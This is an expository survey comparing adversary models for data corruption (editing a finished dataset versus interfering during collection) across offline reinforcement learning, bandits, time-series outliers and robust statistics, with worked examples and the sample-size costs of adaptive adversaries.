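# Data corruption during collection and after it: adversary models and the analysis each one needs

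## Two ways data can be corrupted, and the terms needed to compare them

In statistics and machine learning, data corruption means any alteration, deliberate or accidental, of the records from which a method learns. A method is robust to corruption if its error grows only gradually with the amount of alteration. To prove robustness, researchers assume that an imaginary opponent, the *adversary*, chooses the alterations within set limits, and they work out how large the method's error can be under the worst choice. The result also covers accidents, since a faulty sensor can do no more harm than an adversary with the same limits. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) traces the idea to work by Tukey, Huber and Hampel in the 1960s and early 1970s, which dealt with samples that already exist.

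Corruption is more complicated when someone gathers the data by acting. In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns how to act from a finished log of someone else's decisions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, let an adversary edit that log once it is complete. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, let the adversary act during collection. Comparing the two settings, they explain that a change at one step then affects the rest of the run, because the collector continues from the altered situation. The papers have nearly the same title and the same goal, so it is easy to quote a guarantee from one as if it covered the other.

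### The two protocols

Suppose a clinic adjusts a patient's blood-pressure drug over repeated visits. At each visit, the doctor sees the patient's condition (the *state*) and picks a dose (the *action*). The clinic then scores how well the patient does (the *reward*), and the patient arrives at the next visit in a new condition (the *next state*). Each record in the log holds these four items. The doctor is the *collector*, and the program that later studies the log is the *learner*.

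After-collection corruption, as Zhang and colleagues define it, runs like this:

1. An experimenter gathers N clean records. Each state and action comes from one fixed distribution, and the environment supplies the reward and the next state.
2. The adversary reads all N records.
3. The adversary replaces up to εN of them, where ε is a fraction between 0 and 1, with any records it likes.
4. The learner receives the N records, with no mark on the false ones, and outputs a rule for acting.

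Collection-time corruption, in the version of Ye and colleagues, interleaves the moves:

1. The collector observes the current state and chooses an action.
2. The adversary sees that state and action.
3. The adversary may alter the reward and the next state before the collector sees either.
4. The collector logs what it sees and returns to step 1 from the (possibly altered) next state, until the episode ends. It does this for n episodes.
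5. The learner receives the log. It knows the total amount of corruption but not where the corruption fell.

Neither adversary is stronger in every respect. The one that edits the data afterwards knows how every visit turned out and can rewrite all four items, including the dose, but every record it leaves alone is exactly what the clinic would have logged anyway. The one that interferes during collection cannot know how later visits will turn out, and it cannot write a false action into the log. However, it can send the collector somewhere else, so that later records accurately describe situations the adversary created. Ye and colleagues are a little imprecise on this point. In their introduction, they list the fixed-fraction model of Zhang and colleagues as a special case of their own, but in their review of earlier work they describe the settings as different. These remarks are consistent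 only if the first is about the amount of corruption and the second is about its timing.

Both kinds of corruption can happen in one system. In *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) study programs that train on stored data and then keep learning from live interaction. The data can be corrupted at either stage.

### Terms from reinforcement learning

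The standard model of the clinic is a *Markov decision process*, which consists of states, actions, a rule for rewards and a rule for the probability of each next state. Both rules depend only on the current state and action, so a patient's response to a dose depends on today's condition and not on how the patient reached it. A *trajectory* is the record of one episode, such as one patient's twelve monthly visits, and the horizon H is the number of steps in it. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, such as "raise the dose if the blood pressure is above 150".

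The *value function* of a policy gives the total reward to expect from a state until the episode ends. If patients at 150 go on to earn 5 points on average under the rule above, the value of that state is 5. The *Bellman operator* works such values out one step earlier. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, write it, for a function f that assigns a value to each next state, as

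(𝔹f)(s, a) = E[ r(s, a) + f(s′) ],

the expected reward now plus the expected value of wherever the action leads. If a dose earns 1 point today and leads with equal chance to conditions worth 5 and 3, the operator returns 1 + 4 = 5. Suppose an adversary raises the reward to 1.5. The corrupted operator then returns 5.5, and the difference of 0.5 is the *Bellman gap*, the unit in which Ye and colleagues count corruption.

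Many offline algorithms apply an estimate of this operator backwards, from the last visit to the first, so an error at a late visit carries into the estimates for earlier ones. This happens in the learner's computation and occurs under both protocols. Tampering at one visit changes the data from later visits only under the second protocol.

When there are too many states to estimate each one separately, theorists often assume *linear features of dimension d*. This means that d numbers describe each pair of state and action, and that expected rewards and transition probabilities are linear in those numbers. A plain table is the special case where each pair has its own indicator, so five pressure bands and three doses give d = 15.

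*Coverage* is how well the log represents the states and actions that a good policy would visit. When states and actions can be listed in a table, Zhang and colleagues divide how often the policy visits each state-action combination by how often it appears in the data, and take the largest ratio. If a good policy gives severely ill patients the high dose in 20 per cent of visits and the log shows this in only 1 per cent, the ratio is 20. A stricter condition, *uniform coverage*, requires the data to contain information about every direction in feature space, meaning that the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix is at least some ξ > 0. Coverage matters for robustness because a few false records distort estimates most where true records are scarce.

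The *suboptimality* of a policy learned from a finished log is the value of the best policy minus the value of the learned one, both in the uncorrupted process. If the best policy earns 8 points per patient and the learned one earns 7.5, the suboptimality is 0.5.

A *bandit* is the simpler problem in which the learner repeatedly picks an action and sees only that action's reward, as when a website tests headlines. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) uses it to isolate the difficulty that the learner's decisions determine what data it gets. A doctor, for example, sees only the effect of the treatment given. Because the learner collects its own data, a false reward can change its next choice.

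A bandit learner's score is its *regret*, the reward it loses over time compared with always taking the best fixed action. If two headlines earn 0.7 and 0.5 per showing and the site shows the worse one 30 times in 100, its regret is 30 × 0.2 = 6. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) and *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) both compute regret on the clean rewards, even though the learner sees only corrupted ones. If they used the corrupted rewards instead, a learner could score well by choosing actions whose rewards were falsely high.

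### Independent records, and records that depend on the past

If a researcher picks 100 people at random from a large register, their blood-pressure readings form an *independent sample*, which means one person's reading carries no information about the next person's. Random errors in such a sample tend to cancel, and textbook theorems give the rate.

A log of decisions usually lacks this property. If the doctor raises the dose only after a bad visit, the doses in the log depend on earlier outcomes, which are partly due to luck. In *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011) write that these correlations make even ordinary least-squares regression hard to analyse in such settings.

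The usual fix is a *martingale argument*, which replaces independence with the weaker condition that the next noise term averages to zero given everything that has happened so far. The doctor may choose the dose based on the whole history, as long as the random part of the patient's response still averages to zero. Terms with this property are called *martingale differences*. A typical one, from *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), is the expected value of the next state minus the value of the state that actually came up. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues prove that the accumulated noise in a regression stays small when each set of features is fixed before its noise arrives. After t records, the squared size of this noise, scaled by how much data each direction already has, grows no faster than about d log t. The bound holds for all t at once with high probability.

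Jin and colleagues call a dataset *compliant* if, given the past, every reward and next state follows the process's true rules for the current state and action. This leaves the collector a lot of freedom, because actions can come from any source, even an adversarial one, and one trajectory may influence the next. Bad actions can ruin coverage, but they do not bias the noise. False rewards and false next states break compliance at the steps where they occur. Once the adversary stops interfering, the next outcome follows the true rules again, even if the collector is now in a state it would not otherwise have reached.

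Di and Gu's model shows how this works with corruption present. The learner observes

clean reward + noise + corruption,

where the noise averages to zero given the action and the whole history, earlier corruptions included, and the absolute corruptions over all rounds sum to at most C. A proof can then treat the noise with a martingale argument and the corruption with the limit C.

Corruption after collection needs more careful analysis because the adversary can see the readings before choosing which to replace. Suppose that of 100 readings, 50 are one point too high and 50 are one point too low, and an adversary who can tell them apart replaces ten of the high ones. The remaining 90 readings are all genuine, but they are no longer a fair sample, because their average error is now −10/90, or about −0.11. A proof for after-collection corruption has to account for this selection as well as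 for the false records.

### Timing, knowledge and budget

Any robustness claim has to specify when corruption enters, what the adversary has seen by then, and how much the adversary may change. Terms like "strong corruption" tend to blur these, although each can vary independently. For instance, *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2025) keeps the timing and adversary knowledge used by Zhang and colleagues but measures the corruption budget in whole trajectories instead of single records. Zhang and colleagues remark that their worst-case example still works if only the adversary's knowledge changes, so that it knows just the distribution behind the data and never sees the dataset.

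| Model | When corruption enters | What the adversary has seen | What it may change, and the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | After collection | The whole clean dataset | Any item in a fraction ε of records |
| Tran and colleagues | After collection | The whole clean dataset | Anything in a fraction ε of trajectories |
| Ye and colleagues | During collection, at each step | The current state and action | Reward and next state, up to a total Bellman gap |
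| Wei and colleagues | During collection, in each round | Everything up to the previous round | The round's reward and transition rules, up to a total of worst-case Bellman gaps |
| Di and Gu | During collection, in each round | The past, the current action and its clean reward | The observed reward, up to a total change C |

"Adaptive" is the most confusing term, because two literatures use it differently. For Blanc and Valiant, an adaptive adversary sees the complete sample before deciding what to corrupt. For Wei and colleagues, it chooses the corruption in round t using the history up to round t − 1. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) also uses the second sense, with an adversary that reacts to the learner's past actions. Below, *sample-adaptive* refers to the first sense and *history-adaptive* to the second. An *oblivious* adversary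 makes all its choices before the sample is drawn or, in a bandit, before the learner makes any random choice.

Adversaries also differ in when they choose the corruption within a round. In *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (2024), a *weak* adversary chooses it before seeing the learner's current action, and a *strong* one chooses it afterwards. A history-adaptive adversary can be either. Wei and colleagues' adversary is history-adaptive and weak. The adversary in Di and Gu's model uses the history to set the clean rewards but is strong, because it chooses the corruption after seeing the action.

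All of these models concern corrupted training data. Ye and colleagues distinguish them from test-time attacks, in which the training data are clean and an attacker targets the trained policy during use. Both Ye and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues use doctored traffic signs that mislead autonomous vehicles as a motivating example, but a sign that fools an already trained car is a test-time attack. It becomes data corruption only if the car's log is then used for training.

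## Finding when the corruption enters and what it changes afterwards

A corridor has five positions, numbered 1 to 5. The collector starts at 1 and moves right four times, whatever it sees, and in the clean run it ends at 5. Each record holds a position, an action and the next position. In the corrupted run, an adversary makes one change, so that the second move ends at 1 instead of 3.

| Move | Clean run | Edited afterwards | Collector sent back during the run |
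|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, right, 2) | (1, right, 2) | (1, right, 2) |
| 2 | (2, right, 3) | (2, right, 1) | (2, right, 1) |
| 3 | (3, right, 4) | (3, right, 4) | (1, right, 2) |
| 4 | (4, right, 5) | (4, right, 5) | (2, right, 3) |

The edit changes one record and leaves a visible break, because the second record ends at 1 and the third starts at 3. Sending the collector back to 1 instead produces the path 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, which has no break and never reaches 5. Three of its four records differ from the clean run, but only the second violates the rules of the corridor. The last two follow those rules, since moving right from 1 leads to 2 and moving right from 2 leads to 3, but the collector was in the wrong position when it recorded them.

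Ye and colleagues point out that once an adversary alters one step, it is hard to tell whether a later change comes from that step or from a new intervention. They therefore use the Bellman gap to count only departures from the true dynamics. By this count, the corridor has one corrupted record rather than three.

### What the learner loses

The first loss from corruption during collection is coverage. Suppose the adversary strikes in 10 of 100 runs. If it edits the log, the learner still has 100 true records of moving right from position 3 and 100 from position 4. If it sends the collector back, the learner has 90 of each, plus some extra records from the start of the corridor. In that case, a slightly smaller share of the records from position 2 are false, 10 of 110 instead of 10 of 100. But if the adversary sends the collector back in all 100 runs, the learner has no record of any move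 from 3 or 4, and cleaning or reweighting the data can't supply one.

An editor can destroy coverage too. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Man and colleagues, 2025) reports that corrupting 1 per cent of the data in finished datasets, by altering rare sequences of decisions, could cut an agent's performance by 90 per cent. But an editor has to overwrite every record it wants to remove, whereas the adversary in the corridor removes two informative records by interfering with a different one.

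Interference during collection also leaves no clean dataset to restore. A backup may still hold the original records after an edit, but nobody ever collected a clean version of the run that went 1, 2, 1, 2, 3. If an analyst corrects the false record to (2, right, 3), the correction creates a break in the run, since the second record now ends at 3 while the third starts at 1. The moves from 3 and 4 are also still missing.

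When the corruption enters affects how repair methods can be evaluated. In *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024) replace suspicious actions and rewards with a model's predictions, then measure how close the repaired data are to the originals. They have the originals because they added the corruption to a finished dataset themselves. If an adversary interferes during collection, even replaying the episode in a simulator without the adversary produces a different path, not a corrected version of the recorded one.

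### When a consistency check works

The obvious check compares the next state in each record with the starting state of the record after it. This detects the careless edit in the table but not the interference. Whether it works also depends on how the data are stored.

If the file holds shuffled records with no episode or step numbers, there is nothing to compare, and even the careless edit goes unnoticed. Xu and colleagues explain that when each trajectory is stored as a single sequence, the next state of one record and the starting state of the following record are the same entry, so changing it changes both. For example, changing the third entry in 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 from 3 to 1 gives 1, 2, 1, 4, 5. This sequence has no break, but it contains two impossible moves, from 2 to 1 and from 1 to 4.

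An editor who rewrites three records can also produce exactly 1, 2, 1, 2, 3. An unbroken log therefore does not prove that the data are clean or show when any corruption happened.

A better check is to test whether each recorded move is possible. That would flag the jump from 2 to 1 under either protocol, but it requires knowing the dynamics, which the learner is often trying to find out. It also fails if the adversary uses only possible moves. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2024) assumes an adversary of this kind, which can change how likely each next state is but cannot send the agent anywhere the true dynamics rule out. The corridor jump fits this model only if moving right from 2 sometimes leads to 1 without corruption. In that case no single record looks wrong, and an analyst would have to notice that the jump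 happens too often.

### Three routes by which corruption spreads

**The adversary changes the real state.** This happens in the corridor, and in the clinic it would mean swapping a patient's tablets. Later records follow the true dynamics from the altered state. The collector's policy offers no protection, because the state has changed even if the collector ignores everything it sees.

**The adversary shows the collector a false state.** Suppose a faulty cuff shows 170 when the patient's pressure is 140. The patient is unchanged, but the doctor raises the dose, so by the next visit the pressure is lower than it would have been. The false reading also directly corrupts two records, because it is logged as the outcome of the previous visit and as the starting condition of the current one. This happens before the changed dose affects any other records.

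Corruption can affect later entries this way only if the collector reacts to what the display shows. If the corridor's collector always moves right, then when it stands at 3 and the display shows 1, it still moves to 4, and the log is 1, 2, 1, 4, 5. An editor could produce the same log by changing the third entry from 3 to 1 after collection.

If an adversary falsifies a reward while the collector is learning, the false reward can also change which data is collected later. For example, a website that records a falsely low click rate for its better headline will show that headline less often. The later click rates are genuine, but few of them concern the better headline. If the collector follows a fixed policy instead, the false reward corrupts only its own record.

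Corruption through the reward route can carry over from one episode to the next, which affects what a guarantee covers. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) counts altered transitions when the corruption comes after collection, and altered trajectories when it comes during collection, because one change can affect the rest of the episode. Its certificate compares a clean dataset with one that differs in at most r trajectories. That works well if each episode starts afresh with the same policy. If the collector retrains between episodes, one false reward in the third episode could alter every later trajectory, and r would no longer be small. The 2023 framework of Ye and colleagues avoids this difficulty because it allows adaptive collectors and does not count later episodes as corrupted if they follow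 the true dynamics.

### When the timing makes no difference

The timing of corruption does not affect the data when nothing the adversary alters can influence a later state or decision. The main case is altered rewards with a collector that ignores rewards. The same holds for a false display that the collector ignores, and for a false next state at the end of an episode, provided the next episode starts afresh and the collector does not learn from the previous one. In all of these cases, the log is the clean log with some entries overwritten.

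The editor still has the advantage of seeing all the data before choosing what to change. If it is allowed to falsify ten of the clinic's scores, it can pick the ten highest, whereas a live adversary may use up its ten changes before the highest scores arrive.

An editor, who corrupts the data after collection, can copy anything a live adversary does during collection. A guarantee against the editor therefore also covers the live adversary, as long as the limits on both apply to the same items, counted the same way. A guarantee against the live adversary extends to the editor only if the proof never relies on later outcomes being unknown when the adversary chose what to corrupt.

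### Bad readings and real shocks in time series

Statisticians have long drawn a similar distinction for series of measurements. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, credits a 1972 paper by Fox with separating *additive* outliers from *innovation* (or innovational) outliers. *Efficient and Consistent Robust Time Series Analysis* (Bhatia, Jain and colleagues, 2016) defines an additive outlier as a bad reading, after which the series continues from the true value. It defines an innovational outlier as a shock that enters the series, so later values build on it.

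Consider a series in which each value is half the previous one, leaving out noise. It sits at 0 until a disturbance of size 8 arrives:

- additive: 0, 8, 0, 0, 0
- innovational: 0, 8, 4, 2, 1

The additive outlier changes fewer values than the innovational one, but it breaks the halving rule twice instead of once, since 8 is not half of 0 and 0 is not half of 8. *Comments on "Challenges of cellwise outliers"* (Agostinelli, 2026) makes the general point that an innovational outlier disturbs a single error term, while an additive one also disturbs later terms. The same is true in the corridor, where sending the collector back changed three records but broke the rules once, while changing one entry in the stored sequence broke them twice.

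A few bad readings can affect many rows of a regression when each value depends on several earlier ones. Agostinelli simulated a series with three lags and replaced every seventh value with an outlier. Each row contains four consecutive values, so corrupting 14 per cent of the readings put at least one outlier in 57 per cent of the rows. The default filter of a standard robust method flagged none of the outliers. A different filter, applied to the series before the rows were built, caught all 143 outliers and wrongly flagged 57 of the 857 good values. For additive corruption, it can therefore help to look for bad readings before building the rows.

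Agostinelli also shows that one cannot tell from the data which kind of outlier occurred. The additive series above could equally have come from two innovational shocks, one of +8 and then one of −4 that exactly cancels what remained of the first. A single bad reading is the simpler explanation, and usually the sensible one when faults are accidental. Simplicity is weaker evidence when there is an adversary, who may have chosen the shocks to look like a bad reading.

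The time-series terms do not match the two protocols perfectly. A broken thermometer corrupts readings during collection, but the outliers are additive because the weather does not depend on the thermometer. Whether the disturbance feeds into later data matters more than when it occurs, and the timing is only a rough guide to whether it does.

Bhatia and colleagues report that the conventional view is that innovational outliers are "good" and additive ones are the harder problem. This seems to contradict the corridor example, where the shock to the real state did lasting damage. The two cases differ because one coefficient governs the whole time series, whereas each position in the corridor has its own rule. In the series, the values 4, 2, 1 after a shock reveal the coefficient much more clearly than small fluctuations around 0 would. In the corridor, the learner gains no information about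 position 4 from extra time at positions 1 and 2.

### Identifying a system while someone disturbs it

Recent work in control theory asks when a learner can recover a system's dynamics although an adversary keeps pushing its real state. Kim and Lavaei (2024), in *Prevailing against Adversarial Noncentral Disturbances*, study a system of the form

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + wₜ,

where xₜ is the state, A is an unknown matrix and wₜ is the disturbance. At each step an attack occurs with probability p, and the adversary can choose its size and direction using the whole history. At all other steps wₜ is exactly zero.

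Their method picks the matrix that minimises the sum of absolute prediction errors. The true A predicts every unattacked step perfectly, and a minority of attacked steps cannot outweigh those, much as a few extreme values cannot move a median far. Kim and Lavaei prove that the method recovers A exactly after finitely many steps, with high probability, if p is below 0.5 and the attacks keep the states varied enough to span every direction. This variety condition is a form of coverage. It fails when an adversary traps the system in one part of its state space, as the adversary in the corridor does, so the result would not help there.

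They also show what goes wrong if the adversary can attack at every step. Suppose the state is a single number that starts at 0.5 and halves at each step, and the adversary always adds or subtracts 1 to push it towards the opposite sign. The state goes 0.5, −0.75, 0.625, −0.6875 and so on, changing sign every time. Any method that fits each state to the previous one will estimate a negative coefficient, although the true one is +0.5. Every step follows the same false pattern, so there are no uncorrupted steps to reveal the error.

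Real systems also have ordinary noise, so even the true matrix never predicts perfectly. Kim and Lavaei (2026), in *System Identification under Noise and Attack Regimes*, prove that no method that minimises a single convex loss converges to the true matrix when noise and attacks occur together. They instead use a fit based on absolute errors to flag the steps that look attacked, then apply ordinary least squares to the rest to average out the noise. This works best when attacks are large compared with the noise, since the two are otherwise hard to separate.

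When sensors show only part of the state, an attack can keep affecting the readings after it ends. The method in *Defense Filters for Robust Learning of Partially Observed Dynamical Systems* (Kim and Lavaei, 2026) therefore treats a time step as clean only after the prediction errors have stayed small for several steps in a row. Waiting longer lets old attacks fade but leaves fewer usable stretches of data. If the effect of an attack shrinks by a factor ρ per step, the error bound contains the term (ρ / (1 − p))ˢ, where s is the length of the window. With p = 0.3, longer windows improve the bound if ρ = 0.5, where the ratio is about 0.71, but worsen it if ρ = 0.8, where the ratio is about 1.14. The guarantee assumes that the designer can confine attacks to certain channels.

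### Questions for placing a real pipeline

1. Had the collector taken its last action before anyone could alter the data? If so, the corruption is after-collection.
2. If not, can an altered item reach a later state or decision? Check the real state, the collector's view of it and the reward separately. If any of them can, the analysis has to treat the corruption as collection-time. If none can, the data could equally have come from later edits, and only the adversary's knowledge differs.
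3. Where does the effect stop? It can outlast the episode if the collector retrains, or if the next episode starts from where the last one ended.
4. Does a copy of the data exist from before the alteration? A raw sensor log can correct a false reading in the database, but it cannot undo a dose that a doctor chose because of that reading.
5. Can someone also edit the log once collection has finished? If so, the robustness claim has to cover both stages together.

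## Deciding what the adversary knows when the data are a sample or a stream

An adversary's knowledge is simplest to describe for a fixed sample of independent records, where it has seen either everything or nothing.

For some methods, it matters a great deal whether the adversary sees the sample before corrupting it. Suppose a program receives 10,000 flips of a fair coin and accepts if the number of heads is a multiple of 100, which happens about once in 100 samples. An adversary who sees the flips can make the program accept every time by changing at most 50 of them, or half a per cent. An oblivious adversary with the same half-per-cent limit can only bias the coin slightly beforehand, and the program still accepts about once in 100 samples. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) uses an example of this kind to show that some methods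 need changes to withstand a sample-adaptive adversary.

A guarantee against oblivious adversaries means that, for each possible corruption, the method succeeds on most samples. A guarantee against sample-adaptive adversaries reverses the order, so that on most samples the method succeeds under every possible corruption. The second is harder to get because each corruption may have its own small set of bad samples, and an adversary who sees the data can pick a corruption for which the sample is bad.

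### The equivalence theorem and its price

Blanc and Valiant describe an adversary by a cost function, which assigns a cost to changing a point x into a point y. The cost is infinite if the adversary may not make that change. The sample-adaptive adversary sees the clean sample and may make any changes whose average cost per point is at most 1. If every change has cost 1/ε, for example, it can replace a fraction ε of the records. The oblivious adversary applies the same cost function to the distribution behind the data. It picks a corrupted distribution whose expected cost is at most 1, and the learner gets independent draws from that distribution. Different cost functions give adversaries that replace records, delete them, or only flip labels.

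The theorem concerns any method that uses n records. Collect m records instead, let the sample-adaptive adversary corrupt them, pick n of the m uniformly at random, and run the method on those. If

m = O( n⁴ (ln D)² / δ⁴ ),

then the adversary can do almost exactly as much harm as an oblivious adversary could do to the original method. More precisely, for any test of the output, such as "the error exceeds 0.1", the highest probability of passing that each adversary can achieve differs by at most δ. D is the largest number of values that one point can end up with, counting its original value. For an adversary that only deletes points, or only flips yes/no labels, D is 2.

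With n = 100, D = 2 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives

100⁴ × (ln 2)² / 0.1⁴ ≈ 10⁸ × 0.48 × 10⁴ ≈ 4.8 × 10¹¹.

That is 480 billion records, before multiplying by an unspecified constant, to run a method on 100 of them. Halving δ multiplies the number by 16. D = 2 also requires the fewest records. If the adversary can rewrite a 3,200-bit record at will, the number is about ten million times larger.

The result therefore shows that the increase in sample size is polynomial, but it is not a guide to choosing a sample size. Blanc and Valiant suggest that practitioners unsure which adversary they face should try subsampling anyway. That may be sensible, but the theorem doesn't support it at ordinary sample sizes. For example, it gives no guarantee when 100 records are drawn from 1,000.

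Many methods need no subsampling. Blanc, Lange and colleagues proved that *statistical-query* algorithms, which use the data only through estimated averages, behave about the same against both kinds of adversary. As far as they knew in 2022, every method proven robust to adversarial noise could be written in this form. They also proved that subsampling works against adversaries that only add points, and conjectured that it works in general.

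Blanc and Valiant extend the theorem to some corruption during collection, where the adversary sees earlier points but not later ones. The extension holds because this adversary is at least as strong as an oblivious one and no stronger than one that sees everything. A faulty sensor network might fit this model, provided that each new clean reading comes from the same distribution whatever happened before.

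### Why a random subsample works

The adversary has to act before the random draw, so it can't target the records the method will use. In the coin example, suppose the program picks 10,000 flips at random from a million. The adversary can fix the number of heads in the million, but the number in the sample still varies by about 50 either way, so the program again accepts about one sample in 100.

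Turning this into a proof is difficult because the adversary can still create correlations that remain after the draw. Blanc and Valiant give an example with fair coin flips and an adversary that may change half of them. The adversary makes every flip heads or every flip tails, whichever takes fewer changes. Any two flips the method then picks will agree, with heads and tails equally likely. No oblivious adversary can produce this correlation, because the flips drawn under it are independent.

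However, a random choice between two oblivious adversaries can produce it, if one makes every flip heads and the other makes every flip tails. Choosing at random between two strategies never does better on average than always using the better one, so the sample-adaptive adversary gains nothing over the better of the two oblivious adversaries.

After subsampling, every sample-adaptive adversary is close to a random choice among oblivious ones. The proof works by revealing k of the corrupted records, chosen at random. In the example, a single revealed flip is enough to identify which of the two strategies the adversary is using. In general, once about k = n² ln D / δ² records have been revealed, another n random records are nearly independent of each other.

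But the revealed records also carry information about the clean sample, at most k ln D in total. Given that information, the remaining records may no longer resemble anything an oblivious adversary could produce. The resulting error for n records is about n√(k ln D / m). Keeping this below δ requires m to be about n²k ln D / δ², and substituting the value of k gives the theorem's n⁴(ln D)² / δ⁴.

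The opposite direction, in which the sample-adaptive adversary imitates an oblivious one, is much easier. The only difficulty is that the oblivious adversary has to keep within its budget only on average, whereas the sample-adaptive adversary has to do so on every sample. The sample-adaptive adversary therefore has to undo some of its changes, on average at most 5√m, and a small subsample rarely includes any of the undone changes.

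### Tasks where seeing the sample helps

Some of the polynomial increase in sample size is unavoidable. Blanc and Valiant show this with a task in which the data come uniformly from an unknown subset of s possible values, and the adversary may delete half the sample. The learner has to estimate the size of the subset to within a constant factor.

Against an oblivious adversary, about √s draws are enough, because the learner can count repeats. In 2,000 draws, one expects about two matching pairs if there are a million possible values and about 200 if there are 10,000. A sample-adaptive adversary can delete these repeats, which involve fewer than 400 draws even in the second case, well within its allowance. The learner then sees a list of distinct values in both cases, and needs about s draws, up to logarithmic factors, before there are too many repeats to delete. A task that takes n draws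 against the oblivious adversary can therefore take about n² against the adaptive one, even with D = 2. This means the exponent in the general theorem can't be lower than 2; the proof gives 4.

A gap also appears in a standard statistical problem. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) studies how to decide whether d-dimensional Gaussian data with identity covariance have mean zero or a mean at distance at least α from zero. If a sample-adaptive adversary controls a fraction ε of the data, the number of samples required is, up to logarithmic factors, the larger of √d/α² and dε²/α⁴. The formula for oblivious adversaries is more complicated, but when α and ε are both about 1/√d, it gives about d^(3/2) samples, while the sample-adaptive case needs about d². For d = 10,000, that is a million samples against 100 million, ignoring constants and logarithmic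 factors.

A rough calculation shows why seeing the data helps the adversary here. A natural test adds up all n points and checks whether the sum is unusually long. If the true mean is zero, the sum has length about √(nd), and its inner product with a fresh point typically has size about √(nd), with either sign equally likely. An adversary who knows the sum can add εn ordinary-looking points whose inner products with it all have the same sign, which shifts the squared length by about εn√(nd). A true mean of size α adds about n²α² to the squared length, so the adversary can hide it until n exceeds ε²d/α⁴. An oblivious adversary doesn't know which direction the sum will point, so most of its contributions cancel.

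Canonne and colleagues suggest that if an adversary gains real power by seeing the data, keeping training data secret is a partial defence against poisoning. But their other results show that secrecy doesn't help with *estimating* the mean, which takes about d/α² samples against either adversary. Testing takes fewer samples when the adversary can't see the data, but they give evidence that this advantage disappears for efficient algorithms, since their method for exploiting the oblivious adversary's ignorance needs a slow filtering step. A practitioner with a polynomial-time test therefore probably gains little by hiding the data.

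Seeing the data gives the adversary almost no advantage in the simpler problem of testing which of two known distributions the data came from. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) shows that, up to constant factors, the sample size needed against a sample-adaptive adversary with budget ε lies between the sizes needed against oblivious adversaries with budgets 0.99ε and 1.01ε. (Any other small margin works too, with different constants.) The paper also shows that the required sample size can jump by a polynomial factor when ε changes only slightly, so for some pairs of distributions even a one per cent change in budget could greatly increase the sample size needed.

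When points can take infinitely many values, D can be infinite, and the theorem then gives no finite m. Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025), in *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, describe a class of distributions that a learner can identify when an oblivious adversary adds points, but can't identify from a sample of any size when a sample-adaptive adversary does. The lack of a finite m therefore isn't just a weakness of the proof.

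In their construction, each distribution produces points from some finite set and, occasionally, an indicator point that identifies the set. Without interference, the learner waits for the indicator. If the true set is huge, an adversary who sees the sample can find a far smaller set that contains every point in it and add that set's indicator. The learner then sees two indicators, and both sets fit the data. If the small set were the true one, an adversary could add the huge set's indicator, and the learner could not tell the two cases apart. An oblivious adversary would have to choose a small set in advance, and new points would soon fall outside it. The example is contrived, as Lechner and colleagues acknowledge, but it proves that some dependence on the number of possible values is unavoidable.

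A polynomial increase in sample size can also be too large when the claim is about how fast a method learns. Learning rates are usually stated in terms of the *VC dimension* of a class of rules, which is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "positive up to t, negative above" have VC dimension 1, because they can give a single point either label but cannot make the higher of two points positive and the lower one negative. With VC dimension v and n clean examples, the best achievable error is of order v/n.

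*Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty, 2026) studies an adversary that sees the clean examples and adds more, all correctly labelled. The one-inclusion graph algorithm, a well-known optimal method, can then have an error of 1/4 on a class of VC dimension 1 when the adversary adds as many examples as there are clean ones. If the adversary must choose its examples without seeing the data, the algorithm keeps its optimal rate. Subsampling can't recover that rate when the adversary does see the data, because it worsens the error bound by a polynomial factor, and even a logarithmic factor would make the rate suboptimal. Choosing any rule in the class that fits all the labels is safer. The true rule still fits because the added labels are correct, and the error is at most a constant times v log(n/v)/n however many examples the adversary adds, where v is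 the VC dimension and n is the number of clean examples.

### Choosing which records to corrupt

Two standard models in learning theory differ both in what the adversary knows and in whether it can choose which examples to corrupt, two properties that are easy to confuse. Under *malicious noise* at rate ε, the adversary gains control of each example independently with probability ε and replaces it knowing only the examples so far. Under *nasty noise*, the adversary sees the whole sample and chooses which examples to corrupt, about a fraction ε of them. It can therefore remove the examples that most hinder its attack, whereas the malicious adversary can't choose which examples it controls.

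Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, compare the two noise models for learners that run in polynomial time. With unlimited time, choosing the rule that best fits the sample gives an error of order ε in both models. For polynomial-time learners, whether nasty noise is harder depends on whether the learner has to work for every distribution of inputs.

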